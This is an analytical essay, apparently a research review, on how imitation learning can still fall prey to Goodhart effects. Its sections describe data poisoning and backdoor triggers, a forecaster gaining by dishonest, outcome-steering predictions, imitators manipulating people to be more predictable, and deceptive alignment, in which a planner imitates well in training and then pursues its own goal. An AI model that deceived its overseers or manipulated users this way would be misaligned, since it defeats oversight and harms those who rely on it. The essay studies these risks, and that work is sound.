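A limited search can still be useful. Beam search, for example, keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them. Stiennon and colleagues write that such methods can often improve quality significantly, but can also lead to repetition. In their own experiments, taking the most probable fragment at each step gave better summaries than sampling. Their summaries were shorter than 48 fragments, which may have left little room for repetition. As with regressional Goodhart, avoiding all selection would have lowered quality somewhat.

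### Which claims survive?

Both objections defeat the claim that copying human behavior involves no proxy. Likelihood on the records is a proxy for matching the demonstrator, and overfitting shows that increasing it too far can make the match worse. Matching the demonstrator is also a proxy, since the length of training that gave the lowest held-out loss didn't give the highest human ratings.

The harmless-optimum claim holds up better, because it concerns expected log-loss, whose minimum is an exact copy. The finite-data objection shows that training aims at a different minimum, where a system may invent birthdays that no human would have invented, but it doesn't show that the minimum of expected log-loss is harmful. The wrong-target objection succeeds only if "harmless" means good for users. If it means no worse than the demonstrator, a copy that repeats the demonstrator's superstitions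 is still harmless. Under either meaning, the claim doesn't cover a system that searches for its most likely output.

Neither objection refutes the modest claim that imitation suffers less from Goodhart's law than reward maximization does. Likelihood can be an imperfect proxy and still be less dangerous than a reward with no built-in stopping point. But the modest claim doesn't imply that imitation produces better output. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the summaries written by the system trained to maximize a learned reward.

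## What happens when an imitator's actions change the world it learned from?

An imitator that copies the demonstrator exactly gets the same results only if the world responds to both in the same way. The responses may differ because the demonstrator knew something the imitator doesn't, or because people react differently to the imitator.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify such failures as causal Goodhart effects. In one example, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds enough windmills, they change the wind and the model becomes inaccurate. A planner can break the correlation between a proxy and a goal by acting on a shared cause of both, acting on a link between them, or setting the proxy directly.

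An imitator can do the last of these without anyone intending it. If a clerk apologizes for losing a parcel mostly when she has checked that it is lost, her apology is good evidence that it is, but the same apology from an imitator that can't check is not. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictive model as an intervention, in the causal inference sense.

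### The driver and the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. Causal confusion is this reliance on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them.

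An imitator can have a low loss on the recorded data and still fail when it drives. Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time, in spells that last 20 moments on average, and the light shows whether she was braking a moment ago. An imitator that does whatever the light indicates agrees with her in about 99% of recorded moments, but if it sets off with the light off, the light stays off and it never brakes.

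An imitator that uses only the light, and brakes with the right frequency for each state of the light, has a log-loss of about 0.05 nats per moment, compared with 0.33 for one that brakes at random 10% of the time. The imitator that uses the light also brakes 10% of the time overall, as the driver does, but its braking is unrelated to pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some imitators an extra input showing the previous action, which in the games was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators had almost no error on demonstrations held out of training. Imitators with the ordinary inputs approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the imitators with the extra input had a lower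 loss on the held-out demonstrations but scored worse when they played.

The paper also reports a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove the car itself, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, although the number of collisions varied widely. Held-out demonstrations can detect overfitting, but they can't reliably detect causal confusion, because the misleading cue is just as predictive in them.

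The proposed remedy has two steps. The researchers first train a single network that can run with any of its inputs switched off, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. They then look for the right set in one of two ways:

- They ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.
- They run the candidates and compare the total reward each one earns.

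On the two control tasks, trial runs recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts and identified the true causes. Questioning the expert also helped, and required far fewer answers than DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects the imitator in situations the imitator has reached itself. In the Atari games, only the trial runs worked. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

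Trial runs also weaken the case for imitation, because they use a reward to choose among imitators. For Pong, the researchers compressed each image to 30 numbers, so there are about a billion possible sets of causes. Choosing among them adds some optimization pressure, but only a limited amount, because the search doesn't try every set and every candidate learned from the same demonstrations.

Other remedies don't use rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings to address the special case in which an imitator repeats the previous action. More recent work on robots adds information about what the human was paying attention to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human looked. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl that always stood beside it during training.

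Causal confusion can also affect reward functions learned from human preferences. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers found it in three robot tasks, even when they used large numbers of comparisons. Causal confusion is therefore not a clear reason to prefer reward training over imitation.

### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

A confused driver is an imperfect imitator, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that remains even when the imitator predicts the demonstrator as well as its information allows.

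Suppose half of the parcels that customers complain about were lost and the other half were delivered. A clerk can tell which from the tracking record. In her first letter, she apologizes for losing the parcel in 90% of the lost cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the delivered ones. The customer writes back and, in 60% of delivered cases and 20% of lost ones, mentions that a neighbor saw the delivery van. These rates don't depend on what the first letter said. The clerk then checks the record again and grants a refund only if the parcel was lost.

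The imitator sees the letters but not the tracking record. It apologizes half the time, as the clerk does. Suppose it has apologized and the customer mentions the van. In the clerk's records, the probability that a parcel is lost after that exchange is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75.

The imitator therefore grants a refund 75% of the time. But it chose at random whether to apologize, so the apology carries no information about the parcel. The customer's reply alone gives a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.

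| Who decides | Refunds for lost parcels | Refunds for delivered parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk with the tracking record | 100% | 0% |
| Imitator that uses only the customer's reply | 58% | 42% |
| Imitator that also uses its own first letter | 53% | 46% |

Most of the imitator's disadvantage comes from not seeing the tracking record, but using its own first letter as evidence adds to it. About 87% of the customers who receive an apology also receive a refund, compared with 12% of the others, so a random choice about whether to apologize in the first letter largely determines what the second one says.

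Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In their smallest example, one box holds a prize and another a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. An imitator without this knowledge opens a box at random. It then predicts a prize with probability 1, because every box the expert opened contained one, but the correct probability is 1/2.

They also simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time, and each of the others paid out 25% of the time. The expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past pulls as the expert's settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs. An imitator that learned only from the payouts was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the argument for it rests on probability theory.

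More data doesn't help, because the imitator already predicts the clerk correctly. The failure occurs because customers respond differently to the imitator, mentioning the van after 40% of its apologies but 24% of the clerk's. The equal-distribution result depends on the assumption that customers respond the same way to both.

This is a problem for the harmless-optimum claim, that the policy with the lowest possible log-loss is no worse than the demonstrator. Here, the policy with the lowest log-loss, given what the imitator can see, refunds nearly half of the delivered parcels. A policy that ignored its own first letter would predict the clerk's records less accurately but make better decisions.

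An imitator can sometimes legitimately treat its own output as evidence. In the earlier example of an office with two clerks, an imitator that can see its first letter keeps to the same clerk's habits in the second. This is harmless because which clerk is writing, the hidden fact, affects only the letters. Self-delusion occurs only when a hidden fact affects both what the human does and how the world responds. Even then, the effect is small if the imitator's other inputs reveal that fact.

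The remedy is to treat the imitator's actions as interventions, which means not counting them as evidence when using Bayes' rule to infer the hidden fact. To train such a policy, Ortega and colleagues let the imitator act while an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals which action they would have taken. The imitator's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose.

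For a developer who has only recordings, the general problem was still open when the paper was written. Once the imitator departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that contains the imitator's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different there.

Language models face an extra difficulty because their own words and the user's words are the same kind of text. A model would have to treat identical words differently depending on who wrote them. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the failure with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer corrects it twice. They expect the effect to matter most when the user's messages are ambiguous.

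### Predictions that influence what they predict

People also react to predictions directly. Traders act on price forecasts, and viewers watch the videos a website expects them to like. Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper of the same title. An imitator's output is a prediction of what a person would do, so it is also performative if people read it and change what they do.

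A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that arise after the first model is deployed. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data that arise after its own deployment. A model can have one property without the other, because an optimal model may lower its loss by changing the data.

The standard theory of proper scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied what happens without it. They call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs about the outcome once the forecast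 is public.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecaster could honestly publish 10%, 60% or 90%, because publishing any of these forecasts makes the event's actual probability match it. The table also includes the forecast with the lowest expected log-loss near each end of the scale.

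| Published probability | Actual probability | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

A forecast of about 97% for a bank run has the lowest log-loss. The forecast is inaccurate, but it makes a run almost certain, and a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just log-loss, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is honest and another scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a specially designed rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But such rules are impractical because they make accuracy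 vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this.

A forecaster can also gain by steering a decision. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a manager chooses between two actions. The first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager picks the first, and the expected log-loss is 0.69. If the forecaster says that the first succeeds only 20% of the time, the manager picks the second, which is less likely to succeed but easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that none of them gains when the outcome becomes easier for all to predict.

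Whether training finds such forecasts depends on how it treats their influence. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly retrains its AI on recent outcomes, ignoring how the AI's forecasts affected them. In the bank example, a first forecast below 60% leads to a final forecast of 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the second is a disaster for the bank, even though no step in the training favored it for being predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

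*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can have a much higher loss than an optimal one, and develops methods for minimizing the loss directly, taking the model's own influence into account. This is an improvement for a company whose loss measures what it cares about, but it leads a forecaster scored on log-loss to the 97% forecast.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as a repackaging of Goodhart's law, and the bank example supports this. The 97% forecast is a clear Goodhart effect, because a lower loss no longer indicates an honest forecast. The stable 90% forecast is also harmful, but not because of Goodhart's law, since its loss accurately measures how well it predicts.

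### Could an imitator make people easier to predict?

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, responded to the FAR.AI essay that rated imitation as relatively safe. He worried that an imitator that can act in the world during training might imitate people poorly for a short time while it installs surveillance or makes them more predictable, so that it can then imitate them more accurately for a long time. Filan still thought the essay was probably right to rate imitation as safer than the alternatives.

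Suppose a company gives an imitator one point each time its reply to a letter matches the second parcel clerk's. She refunds the postage 70% of the time, so always refunding earns an average of 0.7 points per letter. Now suppose the imitator could send ten replies that never match hers but persuade her to refund every time from then on. It would lose an average of 7 points over those ten letters and then gain an extra 0.3 per letter, so it would come out ahead after 24 more letters.

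The imitator has this incentive only if its actions can change what people do later, the later behavior counts toward its score, and training credits the earlier action for the later score. Behavior cloning on a fixed record fails the first two conditions, because the clerk's recorded letters stay the same whatever the imitator does. Log-loss also penalizes any probability the imitator gives to installing cameras, because the clerk never installed any. A reply to Filan made both points, and added that reinforcement learning on a reward for matching a person's live choices would reward the manipulation. The system would have difficulty discovering the strategy by trial and error, but might find it if it understood its own situation.

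Training can also meet the third requirement by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a system that predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes less variable at the next step, which lowers the future loss.

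Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never sacrificed present accuracy to make the future easier to predict. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often did so. Each learner's loss still covered only the current step. The change came from selecting learners by their past performance.

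In a second experiment, a simulated news site predicted which articles users would click. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the predictions sooner than ordinary training did, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change occurred only in systems whose accuracy was above 60%.

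Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that a learner would rarely benefit from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the news site. The researchers designed these toy environments to make manipulation easy, so the results show that selection can reveal such an incentive, but not how often it would in practice.

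### Fixed records and repeated training

Training set-ups differ in whether the imitator can change its data and whether training rewards it for doing so.

| Training set-up | Can the imitator's actions change its training data? | Does training reward changes that make people more predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed record of human behavior | No | No |
| Repeated retraining that takes each new record as given | Yes | No |
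| Choosing among versions by their success with live users | Yes | It can |
| Reinforcement learning on long-run agreement with live humans | Yes | Yes |

Training a model on a fixed record removes the reward for manipulating outcomes but can't guarantee that the model won't manipulate them. Hudson notes that a model trained entirely on historical data might generalize badly when deployed where it can influence the outcome. A model might also have learned to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.

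Training on fixed records also makes the earlier problems harder to solve. The general remedies for causal confusion and self-delusion both let the imitator act during training, as DAgger does for compounding errors. A developer who adopts them can no longer guarantee that the imitator cannot affect its own data. As a precaution, the developer can make each update treat the imitator's past actions as given. Ortega and colleagues require this for their method so that those actions are represented as interventions. It also stops an update from crediting an action for what people did next.

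Repeated retraining can change behavior even without any such credit. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyzes a model in which each new outcome depends partly on a stable signal and partly on the latest prediction. Suppose clerks would refund 70% of the time on their own, but they read the imitator's drafts first, and their actual refund rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × the imitator's rate. If the imitator starts at 90%, the rate in the next records is 86%, and after ten rounds of retraining it is about 72%. With further rounds it approaches the clerks' own 70%, even though their inclination has only a fifth of the weight.

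If each extra percentage point in the drafts added 1.1 points to the clerks' own rate, the gap would grow by 10% per round until it reached a limit. Hardt proves that, in his model, a suitable penalty on large predictions makes the predictions converge even when their influence is this strong. They then follow the stable signal's pattern but not necessarily its size.

Language models may already be part of such a loop. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that next-word prediction favors typical phrasing, which people then absorb into their own speech and writing. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that people hired to label training data sometimes pass the work to other AI models. If people's writing becomes more uniform, it becomes easier to predict. Filan feared this outcome, but here it would happen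 without any system having been rewarded for it. A developer who also released whichever version best predicted its current users would add the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues tested.

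## Can an adversary exploit an imitator?

An adversarial Goodhart effect requires someone who gains by breaking the link between the proxy and the goal. In Garrabrant's model, a developer optimizes U as a proxy for the goal V, while another agent wants something else, W. If that agent knows about U, it has a reason to make high U go together with high W instead of high V.

When developers train a policy against a reward model, the policy can be the adversary, because training favors outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Behavior cloning has no reward model to exploit, since nobody scores the imitator's outputs.

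Some forms of imitation still use a judge. In Christiano's proposal, for example, an evaluator tries to tell the human's work from the AI's. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen first wrote that such an AI would have an incentive to take over the world and shut the evaluator off. He then withdrew this claim for current systems, because their training treats the evaluator's verdict as independent of the state of the world.

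Because there is no judge, a policy cannot cheat on a given set of records. But outsiders can still add to the records, and demonstrators can change how they act while a company is recording them. Part of the trained network might also predict the records well and then act differently in other situations.

### Outsiders who plant text

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant text there, hoping that a model will learn from it. Researchers call this data poisoning. In many such attacks, the attacker tries to create a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input.

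Better imitation doesn't prevent this. An exact imitator of a crowd weights each author by how likely that author is to have written the text so far. Suppose an attacker wrote only one document in a million, but put the trigger in all of them, while it appears in one in a billion of everyone else's. Once the trigger appears, the probability that the attacker is the author is about 99.9%, so the policy with the lowest expected log-loss continues as the attacker would. If the attacker's share were ten times smaller, the probability would still be 99%. As in Garrabrant's model, the attacker has made the highest-likelihood policy serve the attacker's goal.

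A real network needs some number of examples before it learns such a pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the size of the model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tested a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

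Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviors need more documents, or whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is also unclear how far the pattern holds for larger models. The company thinks poisoning is somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

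Later studies differ on how model size affects whether poisoning survives further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that planted behavior survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, more often in the larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a milder effect, a shift in which of two answers a model prefers. After training on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size. The near-constant number was found for simple behaviors measured before any later training, so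 it may not hold for other attacks.

If an attacker poisons the training data, the claim that optimal imitation is harmless holds only in a weak sense. The trained policy is still no worse than its demonstrators, but the attacker is now one of them, and the policy imitates the attacker when the trigger appears in its input.

### Demonstrators who know about the recording

People may behave differently when they know that a company is recording them to train an imitator. Suppose the parcel clerk normally refunds the postage 70% of the time, but raises this to 85% during a month when she knows she is being recorded, because she wants to impress her manager. An exact imitator of the records refunds 85% of the time. As training raises the likelihood that the imitator assigns to the records, it moves closer to 85% and may move further from the ordinary behavior the company meant to copy.

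The company might be happy with this, since it gets her best behavior. But suppose the records also include unannounced weeks, and the imitator sees an on-screen notice during announced ones. It then learns to refund 85% of the time when the notice is there and 70% when it isn't. A developer who tests the imitator with the notice on the screen will measure a higher refund rate than customers get.

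A demonstrator with a private aim can do more damage. Suppose one of 40 contractors wants every customer of a certain shop to get a refund, while the other 39 refund 70% of the time. If all 40 wrote equally many letters to that shop's customers, the imitator's refund rate for them would rise only to 70.75%. If the dishonest contractor wrote all of those letters, it would rise to 100%. The effect depends on the contractor's share of the letters in the relevant situation, so having many demonstrators gives little protection in situations that only one of them handled.

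Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get data for later training from outside contractors, some of whom could be adversaries. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such attacks less than that of planting text on the web. In their tests of this later stage, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the percentage, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

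In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposes recording what a group of people type, and suggests choosing happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. This is sensible, but it makes the imitator's safety depend on the developer's judgment of character. He also suggests testing any worry about the imitator by asking whether the real people do the feared thing when it is their turn to choose. That test works for people who behave the same way whether or not they are recorded, but it doesn't detect someone who behaves well when recorded and badly in private. The records alone don't determine which behavior an imitator will copy in a situation that looks private.

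A similar dispute arose in an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper. One reader objected that some of the people an AI imitates might want a large part of humanity dead. Another replied that such people are unlikely to train the most powerful models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the leading models imitate most humans. This reply is reasonable about who builds the models but weaker about who writes the data, since the contractor in the example did not need to build anything.

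### Broadcasters inside the predictor

One of Garrabrant's examples of adversarial Goodhart is the "malign universal prior", in which the adversary is part of a hypothesis that the predictor considers. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, belongs to an idealized predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the predictor relies on the programs that have reproduced the data so far. The predictor's user wants good predictions forever (V) but can check only the predictions made up to now (U). Garrabrant worries that some programs might contain an adversary that predicts well for a while in order to influence the world later (W).

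The argument behind this comes from a 2016 post by Christiano. As Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitators, it has roughly these steps:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these.
2. Some of the beings want to influence other universes, including any in which people rely on a predictor for important decisions.
3. The beings broadcast the very data that the predictor has seen, so the program that contains them keeps its weight.
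4. At a critical moment they broadcast something else, and the predictor repeats it. An imitator would then take an action that no human would take, chosen to serve the beings.

To support the first step, Mark Xu mentions Conway's Game of Life in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The game is a grid of cells whose very simple rules can produce very rich outcomes.

More data doesn't remove such a program. Suppose the honest explanation of the clerk's letters is a program of 1,000 bits, and a program with broadcasters takes 1,010. The second starts with 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. As long as both predict the same letters, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio stays at 1/1,024 however many letters the clerk writes. If the program with broadcasters were ten bits shorter than the honest one, it would have 1,024 times the weight, and the beings would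 control the prediction at the critical moment. The dispute is therefore mainly about which program is shorter.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the honest program is shorter. The beings don't know what data the predictor has seen, so they have to pick a world at random from those worth influencing, and they pick ours only by luck. A program that contains them must therefore specify the beings, this set of worlds and the right member of the set. Leaving out the beings gives a shorter program, which specifies only that the data come from a random world worth influencing and contains nobody who could send a false signal.

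Christiano also relied on the fact that an honest program must specify where in the universe the data come from, which takes many bits and leaves room for a shorter explanation. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to find the same place, which takes just as many bits. They add that if the explanation involving broadcasters really were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

This rebuttal is weakest where it claims that leaving out the beings shortens the program. Without them, the program has to spell out what makes a world worth influencing, which may be unnecessary if it includes evolved beings who would work that out for themselves. Cole Wyeth, a former skeptic, was partly persuaded by this point (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). An honest program has to distinguish a planet with a predictor on it from a dust cloud or the inside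 of a star. The beings care only about decision makers, which gives them most of this information without making their program longer. Wyeth is not sure whether this saves enough length to offset the description of the beings' own universe.

Wyeth also lists many conditions the story requires. The beings' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and allow huge amounts of computation, and the beings must care a great deal about influencing other universes. Their program also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

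Another difficulty is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program therefore can't calculate it either, or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for worlds where people use it. This also makes the argument hard to apply to real imitators, which can only approximate the ideal predictor. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers his own argument possibly, but not likely, correct for the advanced systems people will build.

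A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. Over all the data it sees, such a predictor's total loss exceeds that of the best program it considers by at most that program's length in bits. Another participant replied that this doesn't exclude a program with goals of its own, because the program can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction, and said they might pay $400 for a convincing argument that it does. The arithmetic supports this reply. If the best program is 1,000 bits long and always gives the true action a probability of 1, the predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. Giving the true action a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of loss, so the limit allows about 100 such errors and doesn't restrict when they happen or how much harm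 they do.

To address the timing, Cohen's design in *Just Imitate Humans?* calculates before each action how much it expects to learn from seeing the human's choice. If this is above a threshold ε, the human acts, and otherwise the imitator does. When the imitator acts, the KL divergence from the human's policy to the imitator's is at most ε/w, where w is the weight on the true hypothesis. This is because the expected learning equals the sum, over all hypotheses, of each one's weight times its KL divergence from the combined prediction. None of these terms is negative, so the true hypothesis's term can't exceed the total.

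Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.99 and a broadcaster has 0.01. While they agree, the expected learning is zero. If each becomes certain of a different action, it rises to 0.056 nats. That exceeds a threshold ε of 0.01, so the human chooses, and the broadcaster's weight drops to zero. A broadcaster with a weight of one in a million would not trigger the rule, but the imitator would follow it only once in a million such moments.

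This works only if the true policy is among the hypotheses and the system knows the weight of each hypothesis. Cohen acknowledges that there is no obvious way to extract the necessary quantity from an ordinary neural network.

### Planning without human limits

A less exotic adversary would be an imitator that learns to plan before it learns the limits of human planning. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, David Krueger raised this worry with Cohen. Both expect a good imitator to contain something that plans, because people plan. Cohen hopes this planner will be "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" like a human, but Krueger fears it will be superhuman, because a general rule for planning is probably simpler than the same rule with all the human limits added.

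Simplicity would give such a planner only a temporary advantage, which supports Cohen's answer that the data would soon rule it out. Suppose "plan without limits" takes 20 fewer bits to describe than "plan as this clerk does", so it starts with about a million times the weight. Suppose also that the first hypothesis gives each lazy shortcut the clerk takes half the probability that the second does. After 20 shortcuts the two have equal weight, and after 40 the second has about a million times the weight of the first.

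This elimination works only if the two kinds of planner sometimes behave differently. Cohen and Hutter consider the case where people's actions in some contexts are all optimal, so a predictor could attribute them to either kind of planner. But the predictor must also explain the rest of the data, and a rule that people act like humans in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than a rule that they always act like humans. This reply wouldn't apply to a dataset containing only optimal actions, but people can't generally tell which actions are optimal, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble one.

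They also object that Krueger's argument uses "competent" in two senses. During training, it means doing the careful, sensible work that people do, which looks similar enough to the data. At the dangerous moment, it means taking control of humanity to ensure success, which no person in the data has ever done.

Krueger's reply, that a network might still learn the human limits late, is about the order in which it learns things, not what it has learned by the end. Cohen and Hutter answer a related worry by saying that an advanced algorithm will probably make a small change if it leads to a better explanation. This is a reason to expect the dangerous period to end, but it doesn't show how long the period lasts. An imitator that learns from a fixed record takes no actions until someone deploys it, so a dangerous period in the middle of training does harm only if the developer stops training too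 soon. A system that acts while it learns could do harm during that period, unless a rule like Cohen's makes it leave unfamiliar decisions to a human.

### Would training erode an idle planner?

The hardest adversary to detect would be a planner inside the network that imitates people during training to further its own goals. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, mainly with reinforcement learning in mind. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation in order to answer it.

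In the adapted version, the planner has a goal unrelated to imitation. It knows that it is part of a network in training, and that imitating poorly would cause the training algorithm to change its parameters, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. It therefore imitates well until deployment and then pursues its goal. Its training loss is the same as an honest imitator's, so developers can't use log-loss to distinguish the two. A speaker quoted in *How likely are malign priors over objectives* says that when several models behave identically, the one a developer gets depends on the inductive biases of training, the tendencies that lead an algorithm to one solution instead of another. The speaker adds that researchers understand these biases poorly.

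Cohen and Hutter first argue that the planner has no need to believe that its choices affect a world that continues after the next update. It exists only because it helps the network predict, and everything it has ever influenced happened inside a short calculation. The network may need to know a great deal about the world, including computers, to predict people. But they argue that this knowledge is different from a model of how one's own possible choices would change the world, and that adding such a model makes the planner more complicated.

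Their other reply is that training updates should gradually turn the planner's parameters to other uses. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that calculates what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time, and Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that". The planner's parameters would lower the loss more if they did something else, such as picking out exceptions. The planner can't prevent these updates, because it can only choose whether to approve, and withholding approval would raise the loss and change its parameters even more.

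The argument is harder to make when the planner and the imitating part share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the performer of a song. If the developer stops training it on songs, it will get worse at identifying performers as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They concede that the details depend on the network's design and call their reasoning "not a knockdown argument".

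The pressure also weakens as imitation improves. When the imitator's probabilities equal the human's, the average update is zero, even for parameters that do nothing useful. Individual updates still vary with each example, so these parameters could drift, and a preference for simpler networks could remove them, but neither effect guarantees that they disappear before training ends.

The poisoning experiments give some indirect evidence, because a backdoor is also idle while a network trains on clean data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model's language, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, compared with roughly 142,000 in the model's full training. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data. Together with the mixed results on later training, this suggests that updates wear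 away idle behavior, but not reliably or quickly. The comparison is imperfect in a way that favors Cohen and Hutter, because log-loss had reinforced the backdoor but would never have reinforced a planner that only approves the imitating part's output.

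## How much optimization does picking the best of n samples add?

The argument that imitation avoids Goodhart's law assumes that nobody selects among the imitator's outputs. Developers often do, because selection is an easy way to get better answers from a model they have already trained. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from the imitator, scores each one with a reward model or another proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the imitator, but the imitator and the selection step together form a new policy that favors high scores.

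An exact imitator of the second parcel clerk makes a false promise of compensation in one letter out of 10,000. Customers rate false promises at 5, refunds at 4, requests for details at 3 and refusals at 1. The table shows how often the company sends each kind of reply if it draws n replies from the imitator and picks the one with the highest expected rating.

| n | Refuse | Ask for details | Refund | False promise |
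|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.04% |
| 16 | About 0 | About 0 | 99.8% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | About 0 | About 0 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | About 0 | About 0 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

With four draws, the average rating rises from 3.5 to 3.99. Going from four draws to 1,000 raises it only to 4.10, but makes the false promise more than 200 times as common. With 100,000 draws, the company gets almost exactly the policy it would have gotten by maximizing the ratings.

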